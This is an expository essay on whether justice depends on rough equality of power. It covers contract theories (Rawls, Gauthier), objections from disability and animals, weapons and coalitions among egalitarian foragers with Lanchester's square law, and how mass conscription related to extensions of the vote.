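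His own method is to ask which principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their class, talents or strength. A strong man who does not know that he is strong cannot hold out for better terms. Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, points out that this makes the condition of equal ability unnecessary, because an agreement that people can rationally reach without knowing how able they are cannot depend on their being equally able. She notes that in the later *Political Liberalism*, Rawls left the condition out of his account of the circumstances of justice and assumed instead that all citizens can cooperate fully over a complete life.

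David Gauthier's bargaining theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) relies on rough equality. Gauthier's bargainers know their abilities, and each accepts moral rules only if he expects to gain from them. They divide the gains from cooperation so that the largest concession anyone makes, as a fraction of what that person could have gained, is as small as possible.

Suppose two people can produce 100 together and nothing apart, and each cares only about how much he receives. Gauthier's rule gives each 50. If one can produce 40 alone and the other nothing, cooperation adds 60, and dividing that equally gives them 70 and 30. If the first can produce all 100 alone, cooperation adds nothing and he has no reason to bargain. The weaker party's share therefore shrinks as the other needs him less, and reaches zero when the other can produce everything alone.

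Gauthier does not let people bargain with threats the way Matthew does. He rules out improving one's starting position by making the other person worse off, so a robber cannot count his loot as something he already had. But the bargainers accept this restriction because they want to cooperate, so it does not protect a person if nobody else would gain from cooperating with them.

### Disabled people and animals

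Martha Nussbaum, Brian Barry and Allen Buchanan have all objected to tying justice to power or to the ability to contribute. Their objection, put in its simplest form, is as follows:

1. People owe justice only to those who are roughly their equals in power.
2. Some severely disabled people, and animals in general, are far less powerful than other people.
3. So nobody owes them justice.
4. But people do owe justice to at least some of them.
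5. So the first premise is false.

The argument is valid, so a defender of the first premise has to reject the second or the fourth. The second premise is false of many disabled people. A man in a wheelchair may be unable to work in a building with stairs but able to do the same job well in one with a lift. Stark accepts that an impairment often stops people from taking part only because society has not accommodated it. But she also thinks some people could not contribute even with all the help that technology and political will could provide. Hobbes's claim that coalitions make everyone equal hardly applies to them, since a person with a profound mental disability cannot organise a coalition.

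If a carer stole the savings of a man who would never understand what had happened, most people would say the carer had wronged him, not just been unkind. This supports the fourth premise. The case for animals is more controversial. Rawls thought cruelty to them was wrong, but that duties of compassion, which lie outside a theory of justice, could explain why. Nussbaum believes animals too have claims of justice.

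Nussbaum (2005) traces the trouble in Rawls's theory to his insistence that the parties to the social contract be roughly equal in power and resources. In *Theories of Justice* (1989), Barry attacks the premise that justice applies only between rough equals by appealing to what people ordinarily mean by justice. They think it matters especially when one side becomes much stronger. Buchanan (1990) argues for "subject-centered" justice, in which a person's basic rights depend on features such as his needs, not on what he can do for or to other people.

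### Replies to the objection

Hume and Gauthier would give up the fourth premise. Hume's creatures are owed only humane treatment. Gauthier, in a passage that Stark quotes, says that medicine makes possible ever larger transfers to people who lower the average level of well-being, and that such people are not party to the moral relationships his theory supports. He makes an exception for the old, who have earned their care through earlier work, and names care for the handicapped as the main problem. This reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up a firm conviction about the carer and the savings to keep a much less certain theory about bargaining.

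Others point out that the social contract is only imaginary. Eggers argues that the theory therefore need not exclude small children or people with severe mental disabilities just because they cannot expressly agree to anything. This is correct, but Gauthier's bargainers turn people away because they have nothing to gain from them, not because those people cannot agree. An imaginary agreement with such people would benefit the bargainers no more than a real one.

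In *Justice through Trust*, Silvers and Francis (2005) discuss the charge that the faults of a contract for mutual advantage cannot be repaired from within, and propose keeping the contract but basing it on trust instead of bargaining. Such a contract could include people who depend heavily on others, since they too can trust and be trusted. It also drops the condition of rough equality, because trust matters most when one person could easily hurt another who could not hurt them back.

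Stark defends Rawls by separating the question of who has a claim to justice from the question of who is covered by the rule that everyone should gain from cooperation. People have a claim to justice because they are persons, which for Rawls means that they can have a sense of justice and a view of what is good for them. The rule applies only among those who cooperate, and other principles can settle what they owe to the rest. Cai (2018) doubts that this kind of reply will satisfy those who think justice requires reciprocity.

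It also leaves some out. Rawls thought that any human with the potential for a sense of justice, including an infant, has a full claim, but he admitted that people who permanently lack it "may present a difficulty". Animals fare worse. *Contractualism on animals (1)*, lecture notes by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, concludes that rational agents looking for rules none of them could reasonably reject would not agree to give animals basic rights.

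A more promising reply is that rough equality explains when just rules are stable, not to whom people owe justice. When people are roughly equal, even a selfish person has reason to keep the rules, because others can punish him and he needs their restraint. When people are very unequal, the strong may have the same duties but need some other motive to fulfil them. Hart can easily accept this, because he says that denying basic protection to any group willing to accept the rules violates principles of morality and justice, but that societies have often done it and survived.

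The philosopher Kai Nielsen goes further and argues that mutual advantage cannot be a kind of justice. He holds that appeals to it can at most give a "rational amoralist" a motive for acting as justice requires. If he is right, the objection from disability defeats the first premise as a claim about what people owe, but not the causal claim about rough equality. The weak would then keep their rights even against a much stronger being, such as an AGI might be, but they could not count on its self-interest to protect them.

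How people who cannot resist fare depends on how often the strong act justly without being forced to. In *Beyond the Social Contract* (2003), Nussbaum cites the greater inclusion of disabled people in recent years as evidence that people do pursue justice for its own sake. The evidence is mixed, because many disabled people had some leverage and used it. In April 1977, for example, activists occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks until the government signed regulations against discrimination. But the laws such campaigns won also protect people who could never have taken part.

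Animals are a clearer test of goodwill, since they cannot organise, vote or strike. In 1822 the British Parliament made it a crime to treat horses and cattle cruelly, although the animals could not have retaliated if it had refused. But humans also kill tens of billions of land animals a year for food, many of them after a short life in a crowded shed. Goodwill has given animals some protection, but much less where protecting them would require people to give up a lot.

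## Weapons and equality among hunter-gatherers

Hobbes wrote that the weak could kill the strong by "secret machination" or by joining with others. Both are easiest to study among people without a government, because a bully there has no police or army to protect him. Many hunter-gatherers had no government until recently, and in several of their societies anthropologists found no chiefs and very little difference in wealth. Some think this was partly because every man owned a deadly weapon, but other well-armed foragers had nobles and slaves.

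### Poisoned arrows among the Hadza

The Hadza of northern Tanzania traditionally lived in camps of up to about a hundred people and moved every two to five weeks. The men hunt with bows, using poisoned arrows for large animals. James Woodburn, an anthropologist who began living with them in the late 1950s, argued in *Egalitarian Societies* (1982) that these weapons help stop any man from dominating the rest. Because no one has guards or a locked door, even a weak and cowardly man can secretly kill someone he sees as a threat, by shooting him while he sleeps or when he is alone in the bush.

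Woodburn thought weapons were only part of the explanation. *The Evolution of Equality* (McCall and Widerquist, 2015) summarises his account as seven features that egalitarian foragers have in common, including mobility, sharing, the lack of political authority and roughly equal access to the means of coercion.

In a Hadza camp, a man who bullies his neighbours knows that the other men all own bows, and he has a good idea which of them he has offended. He can make himself safer by behaving better, without anyone having to state terms. A king with a million subjects cannot easily make himself safer this way, and a lone assassin cannot easily bargain with him.

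That every man has weapons may better explain why a society has no ruler than why its members share power. Fear of being shot may stop a man from giving orders, but it does not give people a way to make decisions together. Woodburn wrote that the Hadza had "no procedure for reaching joint decisions", although another observer saw brief discussions. The !Kung of the Kalahari, also called the Ju/'hoansi, talked over their common plans until they agreed.

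Weapons also make ordinary quarrels more dangerous. Knauft, in *Homicide among the Gebusi of New Guinea*, reports that the Gebusi had one of the highest murder rates on record and finds surprisingly similar patterns of violence among the !Kung, the Hadza and other very egalitarian peoples. Much of the killing among foragers comes from men fighting over women, not from removing tyrants.

### Groups that put down bullies

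The anthropologist Christopher Boehm put more weight on coalitions. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he argued that humans, like chimpanzees, tend to form hierarchies. Among chimpanzees, the strongest males bully the rest. Hunter-gatherers maintain what Boehm called a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which the rest of the group unites to dominate anyone who tries to become the boss. On this view, equality lasts only as long as people keep working to maintain it.

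Most of the effort is talk. A !Kung hunter who has killed a large animal is supposed to sit down quietly and say that he saw nothing much. When the others go with him to fetch the meat, they complain that he has dragged them out for a pile of bones. A !Kung healer told the anthropologist Richard Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat begins to see other people as his servants, and that one day his pride will make him kill somebody. The healer said they call his meat worthless to "cool his heart and make him gentle."

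If mockery fails, people can ignore the man's orders, move away from him or drive him out. Killing is the last resort. Lee described a !Kung man called /Twi, who had already killed several people when the community ambushed him in daylight. He wounded a woman and killed her husband before he died. The men shot him with many poisoned arrows, and afterwards both men and women stabbed the body with spears, so that everyone shared the responsibility.

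Boehm first set out the theory in 1993, using reports on 48 small societies. When he later searched several hundred studies of foragers, he found only a few detailed descriptions of a group dealing with a serious attempt at domination. He thought this was partly because anthropologists usually stay for a year or two, often speak the language poorly and have mostly come to study something else. These are good reasons for the gap, but they also make the theory hard to test. A camp may be peaceful because everyone fears what the group would do to a bully, or because nobody wants to be one.

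In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (2019), the biologist Richard Wrangham notes that observers have recorded capital punishment among mobile hunter-gatherers on every inhabited continent, and that the victims were often bullies. He also admits that the evidence is limited because the practice tends to disappear quickly.

A coalition that can kill a group's strongest member protects the others from bullies, but it can also kill any of them. An unpopular person has no protection against it. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, points out that this puts people at risk for being selfish or for seeming to bring bad luck. The Mbuti of the Congo rainforest, for example, once drove out a person whom they blamed for causing a series of deaths by witchcraft.

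### Why throwing favours numbers

Killing /Twi was dangerous for his attackers, and if that were usual, each person in a camp would have good reason to leave the job to others. In *Human Uniqueness* (1999), the biologist Paul Bingham argued that our ancestors reduced the danger by learning to throw stones and spears accurately. Several people could then attack one man from a distance at the same time, with only a small risk to each, so punishing a bully could be worth it even for someone selfish.

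The English engineer Frederick Lanchester had worked out the underlying mathematics in 1916, for modern armies. Suppose two sides of A and B fighters can all aim at one another, and that each fighter on the first side disables enemies at a rate a, and each on the second at a rate b. The two sides then shrink at these rates:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

The quantity aA² − bB² therefore stays constant during the fight, because its rate of change is −2abAB + 2abAB = 0. If both sides fight to the end, the side that starts with the larger of aA² and bB² wins, which is Lanchester's square law. With equal weapons and skill, five men have 25 times the fighting strength of one, because they throw five times as many spears and he has to divide his own among five targets. To match them, he would have to be 25 times as effective as each of them. If he could fight them one at a time, for example on a narrow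 path, he would only have to be five times as effective.

These equations allow fractions of a fighter, which makes more sense for an army than for six men, but a simple game of chance shows the same effect. Suppose one man fights five, and each man still standing is equally likely to land the next fatal throw. The lone man has a 1 in 6 chance of killing one of the five before they kill him, then a 1 in 5 chance against the remaining four, and so on, so he kills all five only once in 720 fights. If they fight him one at a time, he has an even chance in each duel and kills all five once in 32 fights.

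The attackers gain even more. Someone who challenges the lone man to a duel has a 50% chance of dying. If five attack together, each has about a 4% chance, and if ten attack together, about 1%. Doubling the group cuts the risk to each member to roughly a quarter, which is why Bingham thought punishing someone could become so safe for those doing it.

Great skill still helps. A man good enough to win nine duels out of ten would beat five such opponents 59% of the time if he fought them one after another, and 25% of the time if they attacked together. He would kill nearly two of them on average in a group attack, so they might still prefer to put up with him.

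The law favours whichever side is larger. If five of a bully's friends catch one critic alone, they have the same 25 to 1 advantage. Thrown weapons will therefore protect equality only if the people who want it outnumber the bully's supporters and can find one another before he finds them.

People can gang up on someone without projectile weapons. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* distinguishes battles made up of separate duels from battles in which the larger group attacks isolated opponents together, and animals fight in both ways. Wrangham observes that lions, wolves and chimpanzees can kill adults of their own species with very little risk to themselves, and that people have executed one another by beating and drowning.

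Wrangham has two further objections to weapons as the cause of human equality. He thinks selection against aggressive males began about 300,000 years ago, when skulls began to show shorter faces and smaller teeth, changes similar to those seen in domesticated animals. But people were using well-made spears at Schöningen in Germany 400,000 years ago. Other human species, such as the Neanderthals, also seem to have had deadly weapons without developing the same features. Wrangham believes the decisive change was language. A chimpanzee cannot tell another that it wants to kill the alpha male, find out whether the other agrees, and arrange a time and place. People can plan a killing together in secret, which combines both of Hobbes's mechanisms.

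These objections weaken Bingham's account of how our species evolved. They apply much less to Woodburn's claim that a Hadza man with a poisoned arrow can easily kill a stronger man today. Wrangham accepts that weapons made killing easier. He also acknowledges a gap in his own theory. Followers might lose more than they gain by killing a leader who contributes a lot to common tasks, and nobody seems to have worked out formally when the killing would benefit them.

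Phillips, Li and Kendall (2014), in *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, used a computer simulation to estimate the effect of weapons. Forty players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or be selfish, using 25 well-known strategies, and the more successful strategies left more copies of themselves. In one version with weapons, a dispute broke out whenever a player had been involved in 200 selfish moves, and each side had a 5% chance of dying. Over 100 generations, cooperative strategies lasted an average of 5.6 generations longer than they did without weapons, and uncooperative strategies lasted 8.8 generations less. But giving both sides the same chance of dying builds in the assumption that weapons make people equal, so the results only suggest what would follow if they did.

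### Mobility, food and risk

A forager who dislikes a bully can usually leave, because he owns little that he can't carry and often has relatives in other camps. A would-be chief may therefore lose all his followers.

*Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) compares descriptions of four African peoples: the Hadza, the Mbuti, the Okiek of East Africa and the San (including the !Kung). Mobility appeared in 48% of the relevant paragraphs about the Hadza but in fewer than 5% of those about the Okiek, who inherited beehives and livestock and had fewer ways of keeping people equal. These figures are a rough guide at best, because they reflect what anthropologists chose to write about, and only 33 of the 543 paragraphs concerned the Hadza.

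Better evidence comes from !Kung who settled down. They began to store food, compete for territory and share with fewer people, and leaders and differences in wealth emerged. If they still had their bows, these were not enough to keep them equal. But settling down changes many things at once, and people who farm or work for wages may also hunt less.

A second explanation is that foragers have little wealth to hoard, since meat rots and a family on the move can't carry large food stores. This probably helps, but a lack of wealth is neither enough to produce equality nor always necessary for it. The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes points out in *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies* that the other great apes have no wealth either, yet their males form dominance hierarchies. Boehm adds that many settled farmers store crops and own valuable goods, but have no strong leaders and make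 decisions by consensus among the men.

The third explanation is that sharing reduces risk. Even a good hunter often comes home with nothing, and when he does kill a giraffe, his family can't eat it all. If everyone shares, everyone eats more regularly. But according to several studies that McCall and Widerquist review, the best hunters give away more over the years than they get back. Some researchers think these men share to show off to potential wives and allies.

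McCall and Widerquist suggest that the explanations apply to different degrees of equality. Easy movement and equal access to food and weapons may be enough for what they call weak egalitarianism, in which nobody has much more power or wealth than anyone else. The !Kung had a stronger kind, with strict rules about modesty and a network of gift partners in distant territories whom they could visit in a bad year. McCall and Widerquist think this stronger kind developed as insurance against hunger. Their account is plausible, and it gives weapons a smaller role than Woodburn's description of the Hadza might suggest.

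### Armed foragers with chiefs

Researchers have paid much less attention to weapons than to food. The anthropologist Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes (2020), in *Egalitarianism and democratized access to lethal weaponry*, calls them "a neglected approach" to explaining equality. His chapter covers the bows of the Hadza, the spears and spearthrowers of Australia, and the blowdarts of Asia and the Americas. An ordinary man could make any of these weapons from local materials, which is rarely true of the weapons that states use.

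The Hadza and the !Kung fit the theory well, since both had poisoned arrows and no chiefs. The Batek of Malaysia fit it less well. They are highly egalitarian and hunt with poisoned blowpipe darts, but they strongly disapprove of violence. When the anthropologist Kirk Endicott asked a Batek man why his ancestors had not used the darts against slave raiders, the man was shocked and replied that the darts would have killed the raiders. It seems unlikely that fear of being shot with a dart kept the Batek equal.

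In much of Aboriginal Australia every man had spears, yet older men controlled the marriages of young women and often had several wives themselves, while younger men waited years to marry. On the Pacific Northwest coast of North America, people who lived mainly by fishing had hereditary chiefs. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* cites archaeological signs of slavery there. Rough equality of strength protected neither these slaves nor those of the American South.

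In his preface to Moreau's *Social inequality before farming* (2020), Robert Kelly names conditions under which ambitious people can gain power over others. They include a dense population, resources concentrated in one place where someone can control them, and the chance to build a coalition. A good salmon river meets the second condition. A chief whose family and followers hold the best fishing site can feed his supporters, and anyone who leaves has to find another river. He may be as easy to kill as any Hadza hunter, but his followers would avenge him.

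Nobody has separated the effect of weapons from other influences. Thomson and colleagues first treated access to weapons as its own category, but merged it with other kinds of social control because they overlapped so much. Their figures therefore cannot show whether people behaved modestly because they feared arrows or because they hated being laughed at. A better test would compare neighbouring peoples who ate similar food and moved equally often but whose weapons differed in deadliness.

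The choice of societies also matters. Thomson and colleagues studied African foragers because they are among the most egalitarian known. When they first searched a database for material on status in 73 hunter-gatherer cultures, more of the paragraphs they read described hierarchy than equality, though they warn that their search terms may have skewed this result. Recent foragers have often lived on land that farmers did not want, while their ancestors may have had better land, with more food worth fighting over. The Hadza are therefore evidence that a society without rulers is possible, but not of how common such societies were before farming.

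### Equality by demand

In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) argue that anthropologists should stop defining egalitarian societies by equal outcomes, because no society is equal in every respect. Even among the peoples best known for equality, they find inequality in seven areas of life, including leadership, reproduction and relations between men and women. They propose calling a society egalitarian if circumstances allow most individuals to secure their own status, autonomy and access to resources.

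They describe six processes that keep people relatively equal. In demand-sharing, people ask for part of what someone else has, and the owner finds it hard to refuse. In status-levelling, people put down anyone who acts superior, as the !Kung do with proud hunters. The others are pooling risk, building a reputation for generosity, deciding by consensus and moving away. None of these requires anyone to value equality for its own sake. People only have to look after their own interests and be able to make trouble for those who ignore them. This is close to Hobbes's picture of human beings, though with much less war.

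Under this definition, a society counts as egalitarian because most people can defend their interests, so that ability cannot also explain why the society is egalitarian. Researchers still have to find out what gives people that ability, and weapons are one candidate.

An experiment with the Hadza supports the emphasis on self-interest. According to Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026), Stibbard-Hawkes and his colleagues let each participant either give items to a partner or take them. When participants started with more than their partner, 40.9% shared and 30% took even more. When they started with less, 58.8% took from the partner, often more than they needed to make the two equal. In both situations, the most common choice was to take everything. The average division was roughly equal only when the participant started with less.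 In a real camp, the other person can take things back or complain loudly until he gets some.

Women could also demand a share, but they did not have equal standing everywhere. Among the Hadza, only initiated men may eat certain prized cuts of meat. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* notes that Hadza men with better reputations as hunters have had younger wives. When Boehm calls settled tribes egalitarian, he means relations among the adult men. Wrangham finds no consistent evidence that women in hunter-gatherer societies formed coalitions to control violent men, as female bonobos do.

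This partly fits the weapons theory, because in most of these societies the bows and spears belonged to men, and the equality was among men. It fits Hobbes's argument less well, because a woman with a knife or some arrow poison could kill a sleeping husband as easily as another man could, but this ability did not get her the prized meat or, in much of Australia, a choice of husband.

Among the Agta of the Philippines, some women hunted large animals with bows. Anthropologists who lived with the Agta reported that women had about as much say as men in family and camp decisions. But Agta women also brought in much of the food, and their families may have listened to them for that reason.

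## Mass armies and the right to vote

A Hadza man makes his own bow and decides when to use it. In a state, rulers can often choose whom to arm, and for much of history they armed only a small part of the population. When a war required more fighters than the upper class and its hired troops could supply, rulers had to arm men who had no say in government. Since ancient Greece, writers have suggested that many ordinary men gained political rights this way.

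### Horsemen, hoplites and rowers

In *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, the Greek philosopher Aristotle linked kinds of armed force to kinds of government. He wrote that country suited to cavalry is likely to have a strong oligarchy, or rule by a wealthy few, because only rich men can afford horses. Heavy infantry also favours oligarchy, since it suits the rich better than the poor. Light troops and the navy, which poor men can join, are "wholly democratic". In another passage, which *The Hoplite Reform* reproduces, he wrote that after the age of kings, Greek states relied on cavalry, and the horsemen were the citizens. As states grew and their infantry became stronger, more men gained political rights.

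Aristotle also saw that arming the poor was dangerous for the rich. Where light troops and sailors were numerous, they often beat the oligarchs in civil conflicts, so an oligarchy that recruits the poor "raises a power against itself". He advised oligarchs to train their own sons as light troops, which would reduce their need for the poor, and to give the people some share in government, which would give the poor less reason to revolt.

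Athens depended on its navy, and an anonymous critic of its democracy, whom scholars call the Old Oligarch, thought this explained why the poor held power there. *The Old Oligarch* (2012) dates his work, the *Constitution of the Athenians* wrongly attributed to Xenophon, to after 446 BC and probably before 424. In it, he says that the poor are right to have more than the rich because "it is the people who man the ships" and make the city strong. He considered the poor ignorant and disorderly, so he had no wish to flatter them. He also noticed that they preferred salaried offices and left the generalships, where a mistake could endanger everyone, to influential men.

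Rowing did not bring everyone citizenship and the vote, however. The classicist David Rosenbloom notes that Athenian crews also included foreigners and slaves. The Old Oligarch complains that nobody in Athens may hit a slave or a foreign resident, and he explains their good treatment partly by the needs of the fleet. Their usefulness may therefore have protected them from being hit.

The historian Walter Scheidel (2005), in *Military commitments and political bargaining in ancient Greece*, finds that military service and popular rights grew together in Athens for about 150 years. After Spartan troops briefly occupied the city in 508 BC, the Athenians reorganised the citizens into new units used for both politics and conscription. They built a much larger fleet in the 480s, and in 462 they moved most of the powers of an aristocratic council to more popular bodies. Oligarchs seized the city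 in 411, but the fleet at the island of Samos stayed loyal to democracy and won two naval battles. Democracy returned the next year.

The evidence from other cities is weaker. Corinth and Aegina had strong navies under what seem to have been oligarchies. Scheidel also looked at 20 city-state cultures, from Sumer to the Vikings, with usable information about military service. Sixteen of them appear to have relied on mass service by ordinary people at some point. Seven of those sixteen were monarchies, so mass service evidently does not always bring the right to vote.

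Political concessions to ordinary Romans were common in the fourth century BC but stopped after about 300. Scheidel argues that by then the aristocracy could recruit from distant communities whose people were Roman citizens in name but had no real part in Roman politics. Men who lived close enough to the city to benefit from political concessions had lost much of their leverage because others could fight in their place.

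### Discipline, numbers and the price of weapons

The German sociologist Max Weber wrote in *General Economic History*, published in 1923 after his death, that the basis of democratization "is everywhere purely military in character". He argued that aristocratic champions who fought as individuals could not defeat disciplined infantry, either in ancient Greece or in medieval towns, where craft guilds raised their own armies. The towns armed ordinary men because they needed their help, and those men gained political power as a result. Weber also wrote that money played a role, which is hard to reconcile with "purely". Konijnendijk and Echeverría (2023) report that German scholars around 1900 already agreed that hoplites, the Greek heavy infantry, had helped to replace aristocratic rule with more equal citizen states.

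Weber also cared about who owned the weapons. Western townsmen equipped themselves, whereas in Egypt and China the king supplied the army. Weber compared a soldier whose commander supplies his weapons to a worker who must use his employer's tools. By this standard, a modern conscript is more like an Egyptian soldier than a hoplite, because the government owns his rifle and keeps it in an armoury. If political power came from owning weapons, modern conscription should not have produced much of it, though it might have if that power came from being needed to fight.

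In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the Polish-born sociologist Stanislav Andreski introduced the military participation ratio, the share of a population that serves in its armed forces. He thought that a higher ratio tends to narrow the gap between the top and bottom of a society, because rulers who need more people have to treat more people well. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) quotes his remark that the "passive resistance of the masses" is most dangerous to a ruling group when the state is fighting for survival.

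In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the English writer George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, while a cheap and simple weapon "gives claws to the weak". He called muskets, rifles and hand-grenades democratic weapons, and tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical ones. He thought atomic bombs might have ended the centralised police state if they had been as easy to make as bicycles. Because only a few countries could afford them, he expected two or three super-states to divide the world and leave their subjects with no power to revolt.

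Orwell allowed for exceptions to his rule that expensive weapons tend to favor despotism and cheap ones give common people a chance, but there are many. The Athenian warship was expensive, yet it helped the poor because each one needed a crew of about 200. The German revolution of November 1918 began among the sailors of a battle fleet. Many households in Saddam Hussein's Iraq owned a cheap rifle, and this did not prevent dictatorship. The number of democracies grew in the decades after 1945, and several democracies had atomic bombs.

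Orwell's rule is about whether people can get weapons without the government's help, which matters for rebellion, while the Old Oligarch's observation is about how many people the government needs to operate its weapons, which matters for bargaining. An expensive weapon with a large crew makes rebellion harder, but the crew can still bargain by threatening not to operate it.

### A bargain or a threat

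Mass armies could have widened the franchise in two ways. One is a bargain, in which the government gives men the vote in return for service. It may fear that men without the vote will dodge conscription, desert or fight badly. The other is a threat, since an army brings together thousands of trained men who could turn against the government. In the rule p × L > C, L is mainly the loss of the war under the bargain and the loss of the ruler's position under the threat.

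The United States and Canada both tied the vote to military service. In the 1860s, foreigners in the United States who declared that they intended to become citizens gained the vote and became liable for conscription. In 1917, when conscription was unpopular in Canada, the government gave the vote to everyone serving in its forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and men under 21. Armed commoners could also threaten their rulers. In 427 BC, the oligarchs of Mytilene issued hoplite weapons to the common people, who promptly demanded a fair distribution of food.

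*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the two mechanisms partly by timing. A bargain should produce the right to vote during a war, when soldiers are risking their lives. The threat of revolt should be greatest just after the war, before the army disbands, because soldiers who overthrow their government during a war may be left helpless against the foreign enemy.

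The mechanisms should also lead to different reforms. A government can reward conscripts by giving men the vote and changing nothing else. A government that fears revolution should also be willing to make broader reforms, such as holding elections where there were none or letting parliament choose the ministers.

A government can also reward soldiers without giving them any power. The first large public pension system in the United States supported Civil War veterans and their families, and the G.I. Bill provided benefits to veterans of the Second World War. A theory that soldiers got the vote in exchange for fighting therefore has to explain why a government would ever grant it when a pension might be enough.

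### Why soldiers might not trust a pension

Ticchi and Vindigni's answer is that soldiers may not believe a promise of money. In their model, a rich elite rules a larger number of poorer citizens. From time to time the country has to fight a war, which it wins only if enough citizens fight hard. If it loses, the enemy takes a share of everyone's income for good. Fighting hard is costly for a soldier, and the government catches only some of those who hold back. Anyone it catches loses all future benefits. Put simply, a soldier fights hard only if

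d × B ≥ e

where e is what fighting hard costs him, d is the chance that the government catches him if he holds back, and B is the present value of the benefits he would then lose. If e is 10 and d is 0.5, the benefits must be worth at least 20 to him.

The elite would rather pay the citizens than share power with them. But most of the payments would come after the war, when the elite may no longer need soldiers. If the elite break their promise to pay, the citizens will not fight hard in the next war. The model assumes that another war is fairly likely just after one has ended and less likely once peace has lasted a while, so the elite are more tempted to break the promise later.

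For example, suppose that defeat would cost the elite 100, regular payments would cost them 30, and giving citizens the vote would cost them 40, because citizens would vote for higher taxes. Suppose also that the chance of another war is 60% just after a war but 10% in a settled peace. In a settled peace, stopping the payments would save the elite 30 and create an expected loss of only 10, so the elite would stop them, and the soldiers know this.

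The elite would have to hand over the vote just after the war, when breaking their promise would save them 40 but bring an expected loss of 60. They would keep the promise, and the model assumes that they cannot take the vote back later. The soldiers can therefore trust a promise of the vote, though not a promise of money.

If the elite would lose 400 in a defeat, stopping the payments would risk an expected loss of 40 even in a settled peace. The elite can then be trusted to pay, and they keep their power. If they would lose only 50, they would break either promise, so they offer nothing. Ticchi and Vindigni conclude that an elite is most likely to share power when the foreign danger is moderate. Fighting also has to be burdensome enough that soldiers require a large payment, because the elite can credibly promise a small one. Acemoglu and Robinson's model is similar, with revolts at home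 in place of foreign wars.

The assumption that nobody can take the vote back is important, and it was false in the American South. Black soldiers fought for the Union in the Civil War. General William Sherman said that "the hand that drops the musket cannot be denied the ballot", and Congress passed the Fifteenth Amendment in 1869 to protect Black men's right to vote. By the early twentieth century, Southern states had used poll taxes, literacy tests and violence to stop most Black men from voting. The federal government no longer urgently needed Black soldiers and did little to enforce the amendment.

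The model also needs a way to deny benefits to soldiers who hold back. Britain barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years after the First World War, but a conscript who spent a battle hiding in a shell hole kept his vote. A purely self-interested man could therefore hope to get the vote without taking the risk of fighting. Loyalty to comrades, patriotism and fear of punishment probably explain more of how soldiers behaved in battle than the promise of a vote does. That promise may have mattered more to whether people accepted conscription.

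### Conscription and the franchise since 1817

Ingesson and colleagues tested the theory on countries around the world, using data that begin in 1817 in most of their analyses. They started with 9,480 country-years (one country in one year) and left out those in which all men could already vote, since the vote could not be extended to more men. The remaining 1,371 country-years included 47 extensions of the franchise to poorer men, from Portugal in 1834 to Brazil in 1985.

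Conscription on its own made no clear difference. Without it, the estimated chance of extending the vote was about 1.5% a year, whether or not the country was at war. With it, the chance was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. The wartime figure for countries with conscription was significantly higher than the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another. At these yearly rates, over a four-year war, a country with conscription would have about a 40% chance of extending the vote, compared with about 6% for a country without it.

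These estimates take account of national income, economic growth, the size of cities, the distribution of farmland and dependence on oil and minerals. The link between conscription and war also remained when Ingesson and colleagues allowed for differences between countries that don't change over time, and when they looked only at conscription introduced in the previous five years.

The study used votes for women as a check. Hardly any women in the data were conscripts, so a bargain over conscription should not affect reforms that gave the vote only to women. If wartime conscription had predicted those reforms too, some other feature of the countries would probably have been responsible for both. The study found no link between wartime conscription and the reforms for women.

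Conscription also had no detectable effect on wider democratization. Among 6,317 country-years that followed a year of authoritarian rule, countries with conscription were no more likely to become democracies than those without it, even just after a war. Conscription did not protect democracies from military coups either. Argentina had conscription for most of the twentieth century, and its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Conscripts took part in the Chilean coup of 1973. Ingesson and colleagues point out that professional officers run a conscript army, and that the conscripts would find it hard to coordinate a refusal to follow orders.

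Together, the results favour the bargain explanation. The vote expanded during wars, when governments needed men to fight, and the reforms went to the people who were fighting. If armed men had frightened governments into reform, there should have been more democratization after wars, when the soldiers came home.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a government can act on a threat it foresees. The British Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men in February 1918, three months after the Bolsheviks took power in Russia and while millions of soldiers were still in uniform. It could have been trying to avoid trouble when the soldiers returned. But a conference of politicians from several parties had recommended the reform in January 1917, before either of that year's Russian revolutions, so fear of the Russian example cannot have been the original reason.

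The study is good evidence that conscription and war together were associated with votes for men, but weaker evidence about why, because conscription was not assigned to countries at random. Governments that conscript men for a major war also depend on miners and munitions workers, who can strike, and work hard to persuade everyone that the nation is one community. Any of this could help to widen the franchise. With only 47 extensions in all, a handful of wartime cases could also have a large effect on the estimate.

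### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

Rulers have not always been able to field millions of soldiers. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that food was the main obstacle. Soldiers could walk to a battlefield, but they had to bring supplies by wagon or take them from the surrounding country, and an army of a million would soon have starved. Railways could carry enough food and ammunition for armies of that size, and the telegraph let generals command them.

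Onorato and colleagues collected figures for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The averages below are for years when a great power was at war.

| Century | Average size of armed forces | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

At its peaks, mobilisation was much higher than the averages. According to Ticchi and Vindigni, Britain mobilised 13% of its population between 1914 and 1918, and France and Germany each mobilised about 20%.

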